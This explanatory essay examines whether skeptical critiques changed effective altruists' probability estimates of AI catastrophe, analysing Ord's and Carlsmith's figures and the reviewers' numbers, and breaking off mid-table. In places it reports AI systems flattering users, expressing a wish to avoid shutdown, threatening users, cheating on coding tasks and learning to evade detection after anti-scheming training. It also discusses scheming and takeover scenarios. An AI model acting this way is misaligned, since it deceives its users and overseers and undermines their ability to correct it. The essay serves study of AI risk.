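# Did skeptical critiques change effective altruists' estimates of AI catastrophe?

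## The estimates, the critiques and how to compare them

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Its members work on global health, animal welfare and preventing existential catastrophes, which include human extinction and any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential, such as lasting disempowerment. Many of them think advanced AI is the most likely cause of such a catastrophe. Prominent members and funders have published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called "P(doom)". Since 2018, others in and around the movement have published arguments that the case for worry is weaker, or the probability lower, than their colleagues think. The critiques are easy to date, but it is harder to work out how the estimates changed afterwards, because few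 of the estimates measure the same thing.

The probability matters to effective altruists because their funders compare causes by expected value, which is roughly how bad an outcome would be, times how likely it is, times how much of that likelihood a grant could remove. Longtermists, who hold that effects on future generations matter most, count all the lives that a catastrophe would prevent, so the product can be huge even when the probability is small. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued on this basis that even a tiny cut in existential risk is worth an enormous amount. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) disputes his calculation. Spending on AI began small. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, put it at about 5% of the grants from Open Philanthropy, then the movement's leading grantmaker, though career advisers were already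 steering people toward the field. He said that how much effective altruists should commit to AI would depend on how strong the arguments were.

### What has to match

The first thing to compare is the event being estimated. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", a phrase that Hadshar (2023) adopts in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. Extinction is only one way for that to happen, so anyone who gives separate figures for both should give a lower one for extinction. Disempowerment is a further category. Hadshar's outline of the argument separates the claim that misaligned power-seeking will permanently disempower humans from the claim that this will be an existential catastrophe. A person could accept the first claim and doubt the second, for instance by thinking that a world run by AI might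 still go well.

Comparing estimates also requires care about which causes of catastrophe they cover. Hadshar distinguishes misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause destruction, from loss of control, in which the system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the danger from one kind of loss of control, in which misaligned AI systems seek power over people. An estimate for "AI" as a whole also includes misuse and whatever else the person giving it has in mind.

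The estimates also have different deadlines. Ord's figures, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, cover the next hundred years. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, many surveys and forecasting questions use 2100, and a P(doom) given in an interview often has no date at all. For the same event, a later deadline cannot lower the probability. Someone who says 8% by 2070 and 10% by 2120 may hold one consistent view, that most of the danger comes before 2070.

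The difference between unconditional and conditional estimates causes the most trouble. An unconditional estimate is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by some date, whether or not anyone has built advanced AI by then. A conditional estimate assumes that someone has. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 6%, and another puts it at 15%, assuming someone builds AGI by then (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at about human level). The two forecasters agree if both think that AGI by 2070 is 40% likely and that AI short of AGI poses next to no existential danger, since 40% of 15% is 6%.

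If both forecasters then see a few years of fast progress, they might raise the chance of AGI by 2070 to 80% without changing their minds about how dangerous AGI would be. The second forecaster's conditional estimate stays at 15%, but the first forecaster's unconditional estimate doubles from 6% to 12%. Someone who saw only the 6% and the 12% might conclude that the first forecaster had read the skeptics and rejected their arguments, when the change had nothing to do with how dangerous AGI would be, which is what the skeptics dispute. Real cases are messier, because a person who expects AGI sooner may also expect less time to make it safe, and so raise the conditional estimate too. Even so, when an unconditional estimate changes, the first thing to check is whether the forecaster's timelines (estimates of when AGI or something similar will arrive) changed with it.

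It also matters whose estimate it is and how it was produced. A person can change a belief overnight and say why, but an institution's figure might be an average over staff who disagree, or a working assumption for grantmaking, and it can change because its staff has changed. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, distinguishes the probability a model or argument produces from the one a person holds after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. He suspects that some of the most worried people skip that allowance. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a skeptical entry in the Future Fund's AI contest, Bates gave a best estimate of about 1.6% but insisted that a mean is misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

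Small differences between estimates should carry little weight. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord warned readers not to treat his estimates as precise or fully objective, and said they were meant to convey the right order of magnitude. A shift from 10% to 12% in such an estimate is probably noise.

### The critiques, 2018 to 2026

Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave his talk at the movement's 2018 London conference. He argued that even if AI will change the world enormously, working on it isn't necessarily a good way to shape the future. Someone in England in 1780 who foresaw the industrial revolution, he said, could have done very little to make it go better for people today. He then discussed the fear of catastrophic accidents, which at that time rested mostly on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and essays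 by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the standard story, a single system jumps far ahead of every other, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal with disastrous results for everyone. Garfinkel saw no good reason to expect such a jump. He also thought the story had the order of events backwards, because machine learning researchers supply the goal or feedback first, and the system becomes capable as it trains on it. Systems had already learned things nobody could write down as rules, such as how to recognize a face, so he thought it was unclear why they would fail to learn human preferences.

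Garfinkel claimed that the published arguments were not decisive and that hardly anyone had written careful criticism of them. He gave no probability, and he was not telling people to leave the field. He thought AI safety and governance were much better choices than most other areas a person could work in. He returned to the arguments at length in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 9 July 2020). Much of the interview concerned the "brain in a box" scenario, in which one highly general system appears quite suddenly in a world without much comparable AI, and how well Bostrom's argument holds up if progress is smoother.

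Answering questions about the interview in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel credited a 2018 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which argued against a very fast takeoff, with shifting views in the community. So arguments could change minds there, but the views that shifted were about how AI might arrive, and people can revise those while staying just as alarmed. Garfinkel had warned in 2018 that if a community's interest in AI holds steady while its reasons keep changing, that may be a sign of motivated reasoning. He called this pattern "justification drift".

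Garfinkel's talk and interview both came before Carlsmith finished his report in April 2021. Any effect they had on Carlsmith would already be included in his first published estimate and would not show up as a later change.

The next major critique, Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), was longer and more systematic. Grace dated it 31 August 2022, and her research group, AI Impacts, published it on its blog in October. She reduced the case for worry to three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed; if they are, their goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe; and if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. She then listed the gaps in each step.

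Grace argued that "goal-directedness" covers very different kinds of behavior. A system that maximizes a fixed measure of value across every situation has a reason to seize any resource that might help. But a system can reliably tidy a house or run a company's accounts without searching for strange new ways to meet its objective, and buyers may prefer that kind because maximizers are hard to use safely. On bad goals, she argued that the danger depends on how far an AI's values would be from human values, which nobody has measured. Humans already live with differences in one another's values, so an AI whose values are slightly off might be no worse than a stranger in charge. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because a future that leaves out one ingredient, such as our dislike of boredom, could be worthless. Grace replied that leaving out the nose would ruin a face too, yet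 AI systems that learn faces from data include noses.

Against the third step, she argued that humans owe their power mostly to knowledge and institutions accumulated together, and only a little to individual brains. A genius in the Stone Age might spend the day getting water. The Manhattan Project took some hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. By this argument, an AI somewhat cleverer than any person should not out-invent a whole society, and its earnings may go to its owners. Grace conceded that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating, which weakens the argument considerably once there are many such systems.

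Grace presented these points as a list of gaps in the argument, some of which she thought someone could probably fill, and she gave no overall probability. Within months, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, arguing that existing work already answered her objections or that they didn't apply to a slightly different version of the argument. They also thought current alignment techniques were probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe, but they took no position on how hard the problem would ultimately be. Readers who wanted a revised probability had to work it out from the exchange themselves.

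David Thorstad, a philosopher whose work has appeared through Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, started a blog in 2022. In his announcement, *New blog*, he wrote that he thought existential risk was substantially lower than many leading effective altruists take it to be. He argued for this in a series called "Exaggerating the risks", which was still growing when he described it in a later overview, *Blog update*, so it has no single publication date. In response to Carlsmith, he argued that almost any agent, even a toddler or a toad, would be better placed to get what it wants if it had more power, but that this doesn't show the agent is disposed to disempower humanity. He thought the claim about disposition was the one that needed an argument.

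Some researchers had tried to supply that argument mathematically, with theorems meant to show that agents with a wide range of goals would tend to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raised five challenges to those theorems. Philosophers still disagree, and neither side has clearly won. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, built a formal framework and concluded that the idea that power is useful for almost any purpose contains some truth but may have limited value for prediction.

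In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, posted on 23 January 2023, Sempere focused less on any one premise than on how a community comes to believe a chain of them. He distrusted long arguments built from imprecise concepts, many of which dated from before deep learning. He accepted that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous but doubted that this says much about particular systems in the next few decades. His most distinctive argument was that selection skews which arguments get made. A small group of able people had spent years producing reasons to worry, but no comparable group had spent years producing reasons not to, because people who find the idea silly work on something else. The arguments people see would then favor alarm even if alarm were unwarranted. He compared this to the advantage that full-time religious apologists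 have over their casual opponents. He acknowledged that the effect does not show that a view is false.

Sempere also gave his own estimates, which were not low, though they were lower than those of the people he was criticizing. He had in mind people who put AI doom at 80% by 2070, and he mentioned meeting one who said 96%. He gave around a 40% chance that building advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and financially feasible by 2070, and around a 10% chance of doom. He did not say whether the 10% was unconditional, but if it was, and if it also referred to 2070, it implies roughly a 25% chance of catastrophe in worlds where such AI becomes feasible. He added that the gap between his view and the more alarmed ones did not matter all that much for practical purposes, though it left him somewhat keener on measures like bunkers that guard against many dangers at once. This may help explain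 why some people show no sign of updating, since someone whose plans would be the same at 5% and at 15% has little reason to revise their estimate in public.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two machine learning researchers, made the most optimistic technical case. Belrose (2023) introduced part of it, called the white box argument, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* on 16 September 2023. She argued that developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Later that autumn, the pair expanded the case in "AI is easy to control" and put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. They reasoned that developers control everything a model sees, can reset it and repeat an experiment exactly, and train it by a method that would tend to dismantle any circuitry used for secret plotting and reuse it for the training task.

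Byrnes (2023) replied quickly in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, dated 1 December 2023, with two main objections. The first was that even if a simple technical solution exists, somebody may fail to use it, or may deliberately build an AI that wants something badly and pursues it without restraint. The second was that Pope and Belrose assumed future AI will resemble today's language models. Byrnes argued that a system that keeps learning as it thinks, as a brain does, would not be the same system after each experiment, and that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. He thought no one could weigh the matter fairly and put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover ever happening as low as 1%. But Pope and Belrose's 1% was for extinction, which excludes a takeover that leaves people alive. The two sides did disagree a great deal, but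 comparing their figures directly does not show exactly how much.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 27 February 2024) disputes an argument from a later report by Carlsmith about scheming, where an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power afterwards. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, while a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific one, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one. Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would rule out machine learning as we know it. Their example was a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Almost every function that fits those examples gets the remaining sums wrong, yet networks do learn to add. They concluded that training must strongly favor some solutions over others, and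 that counting the possible solutions can't show which ones.

It works well as a reply to that argument. It is less clear whether it bears on scheming itself, since a network that has merely memorized its examples fails when researchers test it on new ones, while a schemer would pass such tests on purpose. Carlsmith told them that he relied more on a looser version, which holds that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. They thought the looser version failed for the same reason. Refuting an argument should lower someone's estimate only if they relied on it, and by this account Carlsmith relied only partly on the stricter version.

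*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published on 25 November and then shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacked the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It objected that the book offers parables in place of evidence and makes no falsifiable predictions about present systems. It argued that the bad behavior the book cites, such as blackmail or cheating on coding tasks, looks human rather than alien. It also rejected the claim that engineers will get only one try, because AI systems will pass through a long middle range of power in which people can notice problems and fix them. Forum readers replied that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so asking for evidence now begs the question. The critique is only loosely internal to effective altruism, since Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run the company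 Mechanize and report that critics say its work will destroy the world. The critique targeted near-certainty of doom, so a reader could accept all of it and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

The most recent critique is *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, which the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) published on 11 June 2026. It applies a statistical effect known as the optimizer's curse. When people estimate the value of many causes, each estimate contains some error, and the top-ranked cause is likely to be one whose value was overestimated. The effect is larger when the estimates are more uncertain, and few are as uncertain as those for existential risk. The argument would apply even if every individual premise about AI were sound. The blogger claims no expertise in the subject, does not call the article rigorous, and thanked Thorstad for looking it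 over.

### Three explanations for a changed number

Suppose someone published one estimate before some of these critiques and a different one after. The estimate may have fallen because the critics persuaded that person that the danger was smaller. It may have risen because the person looked into the objections and found them weak, or met better arguments on the other side. Or it may have changed mostly because of capability news, meaning public evidence that AI systems can do more, or less, than people expected.

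Whether an estimate moved toward the critics depends on which critic is meant. An estimate that rises from 5% to 10% moves toward Sempere's and away from Pope and Belrose's. Garfinkel and Grace give no figure in the critiques described here, although several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own. When critics give no number, it is sensible to expect people they persuaded to lower their estimates, or at least to say that the argument now looks weaker.

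News about AI capabilities can also move estimates in either direction. Faster progress shortens timelines, which raises an unconditional estimate with an early deadline. But Barnett and colleagues cite the same series of models, from GPT-1 to GPT-5, as evidence that developers can make AI steadily more controllable. Someone who agrees might lower their conditional estimate while raising their estimate of the chance of AGI, and these changes could cancel out, leaving the unconditional estimate the same. Hadshar, however, reported experiments on earlier models in which larger ones were more prone to flatter users and to express a wish to avoid shutdown.

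The most direct evidence of why someone changed an estimate is the reason they give. It deserves considerable weight, especially when they name an argument or event and say which part of the estimate it changed. It is not conclusive, because people often reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and Sempere described strong social pressure in his own circle to accept one side's answers. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of them skeptics. One agreed that details of what current systems can do mattered little to their view of the danger, and another guessed that their view rested 60% on theory and 40% on examples. People like that should be open to conceptual criticism of the kind Grace and Thorstad wrote, and their conditional estimates should change little when a new AI model comes out.

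Timing is weak evidence that a critique changed someone's estimate. Grace's list went up in October 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, Sempere posted his notes in January 2023, and GPT-4 followed in March. An estimate that changed in the middle of 2023 came after all of them, so its timing can't show which one caused the change. The direction of the change helps a little, since the critiques give reasons to lower an estimate and fast progress mostly gives reasons to raise it, but a person who took both seriously might publish no change. Timing is more useful for ruling out explanations, because a critique cannot have caused a revision that came before it.

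Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. Researchers can ask people for a probability, have them read the other side's arguments or debate its supporters, and then ask again about the same event, deadline and conditions. If the exchange is short, little news about AI capabilities can arrive during it, and a comparison group that never meets the other side can show the effect of any that does. But these experiments measure how much argument changes the estimates of people who agree to take part. The effect may have been different for Ord, Carlsmith or foundation staff reading a blog post on their own.

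## Toby Ord's one in ten

*The Precipice* came out in March 2020, after Garfinkel's London talk and before nearly all the other critiques. It gives Ord's best guesses at the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He puts unaligned AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. His total for all causes is 1 in 6, so AI makes up more than half of it. Other people, including forecasters in a later tournament, came to compare their own estimates with his 1 in 10 for AI.

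Ord's 10% estimate includes existential catastrophes in which humanity survives, as well as extinction. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said it wasn't clear that even an AI that went badly wrong would want to kill everyone, and that it might keep people around for its own purposes. He would still call that an existential catastrophe and date it to when humanity lost its potential, even if the visible damage came later.

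In his estimates, Ord also allowed for people responding to the danger. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his total would be about 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6 if the world mostly ignored these threats. He expected near misses and obviously powerful technology to make people take them seriously. Good news about AI policy should therefore lower his estimate only if it is better than he already expected.

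Ord is less clear about which AI catastrophes he was counting. The book focuses on an AI system seizing control, but also mentions a slow slide into a world run by AI, and deliberate misuse. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that he never says whether the 1 in 10 includes these. If it leaves them out, his estimate for AI as a whole would be higher.

### How he got there

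In the book, Ord starts with about a one in two chance that AI agents will outperform humans at almost every task within the coming century, which he takes to be the overall view of AI experts. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if someone does build an AI more intelligent than humanity, he thought there was an 80% chance that humans would come through the transition still in charge of their future. That leaves a conditional estimate of 1 in 5 that they would not. Multiplying it by the one in two chance gives his unconditional estimate of 1 in 10 (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1).

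Ord based the 50% partly on his own knowledge of the field, but he also noted that surveys of AI experts and of the public gave about the same figure. Those surveys are less reliable than they sound. *Critical Review of The Precipice*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020, draws attention to one of the book's footnotes. Researchers asked when AI would beat humans at every task gave 2061, on average, as the date by which this was 50% likely. Others, asked about every occupation, gave 2138, which is outside Ord's hundred years.

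Ord based the 20% on an argument rather than a survey. He argued that humans control the Earth's future because of their unusual mental abilities, and that building something with more of those abilities would put that control in doubt. The people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult, and he didn't see how anyone could be much more than 80% confident of success.

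Koehler asked Ord whether such deep uncertainty should make a person start from a low probability and wait for strong evidence. Ord said no. A skeptical starting point might be useful in science, for instance to guard against false positives, but he didn't think a rational person forms beliefs that way. He would start with a chance of losing control somewhere between 5% and 95%. Combined with his 50% for the arrival of such AI, even the bottom of that range gives a 2.5% overall chance of losing control, so anyone who accepts his starting point will find it hard to end up with a tiny number. Much of the disagreement between Ord and his critics is about that starting point.

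He also said he would be "a lot less worried" if advanced AI turned out to be a system that only answered questions, and nobody was able or willing to turn it into an agent (a system that acts in the world to achieve goals).

Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. In his book, Ord imagines a more skeptical reader who puts the danger from AI at 1 in 100, and says their views are not so far apart, because it doesn't take that much evidence to move someone from one figure to the other. The odds are 1 to 9 for Ord and 1 to 99 for the skeptic, so a single piece of evidence that is eleven times as likely to turn up if AI is safe as if it isn't would move someone from Ord's estimate to the skeptic's. Ord adds that a danger of either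 size would be a key global priority, so a critic would have to persuade him that the risk was well below 1 in 100 to change much about what he thought people should do.

### A review that reached 1 in 2,000

*Critical Review of The Precipice* does argue for a number that low. It accepts Ord's first step, a 50% chance of AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything within a century, at least as a rough figure. It then divides his second step into three conditions: the AI must gain the power to dominate humanity, it must have a reason to, and the result must be either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The review calls each of these unlikely, takes "unlikely" to mean 10%, and multiplies the four probabilities to get 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Ord's estimate is 200 times as high.

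On power, the review argues that intelligence alone doesn't bring control. Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who gained a large share of the world's power. The review replies that none of them was the greatest mind of his generation, and that they mostly took over existing organizations by winning loyalty and inspiring fear, which an AI without a body might find hard. On motive, it objects that Ord's argument assumes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward. People often settle for what is good enough, and an AI might too. On permanence, it argues that an AI able to make its own decisions could also change its goals, so bad initial goals need not be permanent.

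The last of these seems the weakest. One reader replied that there was little reason to hope an AI misaligned enough to subjugate humanity would later change its motives and set people free, and put the chance that it would below 1%. The reader also worked through the review's steps with different numbers, first for a single AI that overpowers everyone else and then for many AI systems that take power together.

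| | AI that outperforms humans within a century | Catastrophe, given such AI | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| *Critical Review* | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Reader, single AI | 80% | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Reader, many AIs | 80% | about 10% | about 8% |

The reader's answer rose from about 1% to about 8%, mostly because the second version combined power and motive into a single step. If many AI systems want power, they may well be able to take it together, so it would be a mistake to treat power and motive as separate steps that each cut the probability by a factor of ten. The review says that each of its probabilities assumes the earlier steps have happened, but its low total depends on giving every step the same 10%.

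The review also criticizes the book for never showing how Ord arrived at his numbers, which it says makes them impossible to check. This is a fair criticism of the book, though Ord had given the two-step version in the interview that March. He seems never to have published a reply.

### The talk of February 2024

Ord reviewed his estimates at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 4 February 2024. By then Grace, Sempere and Thorstad had published their critiques, and the public had been using ChatGPT for more than a year. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he identified three changes in AI since he wrote the book.

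One change was in the kind of AI system at the frontier. When Ord was writing The Precipice, the leading work on AGI used game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which learned by reinforcement to beat an opponent whatever the opponent did. By 2024 it used language models, which learn by predicting human text. These are not inherently agents, so the scenario he had taken from Yudkowsky and Bostrom "doesn't directly apply", which he called a big deal. He thought a lab might be able to build a safe AGI that was not an agent and use it to help make agents safe, or governments might outlaw advanced agents and keep the benefits of everything else. Language models had also been trained on about a trillion words of human writing, much of it about people judging one another's behavior. Ord said it was no longer hard to give an AI enough information about human values, and the challenge now was to make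 it care about them. He also thought that learning from human text might make progress level off around the human level, whereas Yudkowsky had expected AI to go straight past it.

He saw drawbacks in the same change. He thought people would probably build powerful agents out of language models. Training had also become so expensive that AI labs he described as once quite academic and cautious now depended on corporate partners, who wanted more control and wanted products quickly.

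The next change came in 2023, when Microsoft and Google joined the race among OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened some of its users. Ord worried that Microsoft and Google understood the dangers less well than the labs did, and that they would push for riskier releases, resist regulation and make it harder for a lab to stop if a system looked too dangerous.

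The third was government attention. Within about sixteen months, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, prominent AI scientists signed a statement on the risk of extinction, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a summit in Britain. Ord called this an amazing shift.

Ord thought the effects of language models were mixed, the racing was bad and the governance was good. He knew the audience wanted new numbers but gave none, explaining that the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and "none of them have moved that far". He said climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while for AI there had been many changes "but no clear direction for the overall risk".

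Several of Ord's points about language models resemble points that critics had already made. Garfinkel had doubted that AI systems would fail to learn human preferences, or that one system would suddenly leap ahead. The forum review had objected that Ord was assuming a reward-maximizing agent. But Ord mentions none of these critics in the talk. The only person he credits with a correct prediction is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who is himself worried about AI and who foresaw that AI systems would read vast amounts of human writing. Ord says the arrival of language models changed his picture, and the critics may just have described in advance what he later saw happen. He could have absorbed their arguments without saying so, but nothing in the talk shows that he did.

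In 2020 Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would be a lot less worried if AI was not an agent and nobody could or would make it one. By 2024 the first condition held but the second did not, which fits his description in the talk of language models' effect as mixed.

### What a rounded number can hide

"None of them have moved that far" is a weaker statement than it may sound, because the estimates are rounded to the nearest power of ten. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calculated that any probability between about 3% and 32% rounds to 1 in 10, since the halfway point between two powers of ten on a logarithmic scale is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, from either.

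Suppose the critics had persuaded Ord to halve his conditional estimate, from 20% to 10%. With the chance of advanced AI still at 50%, his unconditional estimate would fall from 10% to 5%, which he could still print as 1 in 10 if he rounded to the nearest power of ten. Ord's table is a little finer than that, since it includes figures like 1 in 30. If the available steps are 1 in 3, 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, then 1 in 10 covers roughly 6% to 18%, and an estimate could still triple without changing the printed figure.

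In the talk, Ord said that nuclear risk had gone up and gave several reasons, but he did not replace his estimate of 1 in 1,000. His remarks about the direction of change are therefore more informative than his numbers. He reported no direction for AI, which is decent evidence that neither the critics nor the news had moved him far either way by early 2024. His view could still have shifted slightly, or undergone large shifts that canceled out.

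### Statements since then

Ord seems to have published no new probability of AI catastrophe since 2020, though he has continued to discuss the risk. In the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (27 November 2025), the host noted that his book had called AI the most speculative of the major risks. Ord answered that it was "certainly less speculative now", and pointed to the extinction statement that leaders of the top AI companies had signed. He still thought one should respect the able people in the field who considered the danger overblown. He also said that AI currently posed the most risk of any threat, especially for this decade.

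He had also changed his description of the technology. Developers had begun using reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming, and he thought this had made the models more like agents again, which he found "quite sad". He described tests in which models reasoned about how to deceive the people examining them. In one OpenAI experiment, researchers tried to train a model out of such scheming, and it learned to avoid detection instead. He had therefore lost some of the reassurance he had found in language models in 2024, and he again attributed the change to what AI systems were doing. But he was grateful that the models' reasoning appeared in readable English, which nobody had planned, because people could still catch them scheming.

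In March 2026, Ord gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defined as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress (Ord 2026, *Broad Timelines*). His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years, which leaves about a 10% chance that it takes longer and roughly a 90% chance that it arrives within a century. In 2020 he had put the chance of AI more intelligent than humanity within a century at 50%. The definitions differ, but the new one seems at least as demanding, so the increase is probably real.

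This makes it unlikely that both parts of his old estimate are unchanged. If he still thinks such AI would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe, his unconditional estimate should now be about 18%. If his unconditional estimate is still 10%, the conditional one must have dropped to about 11%, which would be a substantial move toward the critics. Either result could be rounded to 1 in 10, and Ord has not said which is closer to his view.

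Ord's most recent long interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), took place on 2 July 2026 and came out on 6 August. He repeated the 2038 median and said that AI systems helping to improve AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion. He expected more gradual progress that people could watch and correct, which he thought somewhat safer than the older picture of a program rewriting itself overnight. But even a temporary burst of progress, he thought, could let capabilities advance faster than safety work, or let a scheming model pass its goals on to its successor. He favored a moratorium on superintelligence. Wiblin's summary of the conversation includes only one probability of extinction, an illustration in which Ord said that even a 1% chance would mean roughly 80 million expected deaths.

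## Joe Carlsmith's report: from 5% to more than 10%

Ord reached his 10% by multiplying two numbers, whereas Carlsmith multiplied six. Carlsmith defined each number and gave a reason for it, so his critics could show exactly where they disagreed. He had joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019, on a team that investigated the beliefs behind its grantmaking. Carlsmith (2025) writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the team wanted to explain its reasoning about AI so that a thoughtful person who didn't trust the staff could follow it, and then either accept it or tell them where they had gone wrong. But when he announced the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he told readers that it contained his rough, unstable personal views, not those of Open Philanthropy.

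Some of the skeptics had influenced the report before it came out. Carlsmith thanks Garfinkel and Grace for comments on earlier versions, and he cites Garfinkel's 2018 talk and 2020 interview. He also relied less than earlier writers on ideas Garfinkel had criticized, such as a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a single system dominating the world. Garfinkel had worried that the reasons for alarm kept changing. Carlsmith answered that his own main reason had stayed much the same. He thought advanced AI agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were bad, might have an incentive to disempower people.

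### Six premises

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that are "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware", which he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would help with those objectives. All six premises concern what will happen by 2070, and each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

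He gave a 65% chance that building APS systems would become possible and financially feasible. He based this estimate mostly on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other research at Open Philanthropy. He encouraged readers with different forecasts to substitute their own.

If such systems were feasible, he thought it 80% likely that there would be strong incentives to build them, since running a company or working as a personal assistant seems to require planning and a rich understanding of the world. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do such work without forming an agent. Multiplying 65% by 80% gives a 52% chance that such systems would be feasible and that there would be strong incentives to build them.

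The third premise is about alignment, and Carlsmith found it much harder to assess. The premise is that an AI that avoids seizing power will be much harder to build than one that would seek power once deployed but still looks attractive enough to deploy. The AI only has to avoid seizing power in the situations it actually meets, not behave well in every possible situation. In a March 2022 talk, Carlsmith compared misalignment to an employee stealing the company's money in some clever way. That employee is competently doing the wrong thing, whereas one who gives a bad presentation is merely incompetent.

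Carlsmith gave two reasons to expect problems with an AI's objectives. If a system is trained to earn high ratings from a human judge, deceiving the judge may work as well as doing what the judge wants. And selecting systems for good results doesn't guarantee that they will care about those results. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet many people use birth control. But he also thought that strong selection against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, that only some systems would have a reason to fake good behavior, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems. He settled on 40%, which brings the cumulative probability to 21%.

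He then gave a 65% chance that some deployed systems would seek power in ways that together did more than $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. He expected smaller failures, or "warning shots", to come first, and much of the remaining 35% covers cases where people respond to them well enough to prevent damage on that scale. Multiplying the 65% by his earlier estimates gives about 14%.

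There is a big difference between $1 trillion of damage and the end of human control, and Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that the one would grow into the other, with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered. Finally, he gave a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. He said he hadn't thought about that premise very much. The whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

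or about 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, for example if somebody built such a system out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to.

Carlsmith acknowledged that this number was unstable. When he put low and high values into every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also had two doubts about the whole exercise. The scenario seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and such detailed visions are usually wrong. And the people he discussed the subject with most were his friends and colleagues, who worried about AI far more than most people do.

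### Twelve reviews

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft and give their own probability for each premise. Carlsmith (2021) published the reviews that their writers agreed to make public in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on 16 December 2021. He added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, so the other ten were public before he revised his estimate in May 2022. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to have it published.

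Levinstein, Thorstad, Tarsney and David Wallace are philosophers. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AI progress, and Neel Nanda is an AI safety researcher. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. The last column of the table below gives conditional estimates, which are each person's overall estimate divided by their estimate for APS systems.

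| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe, given such systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | above 77% | about 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
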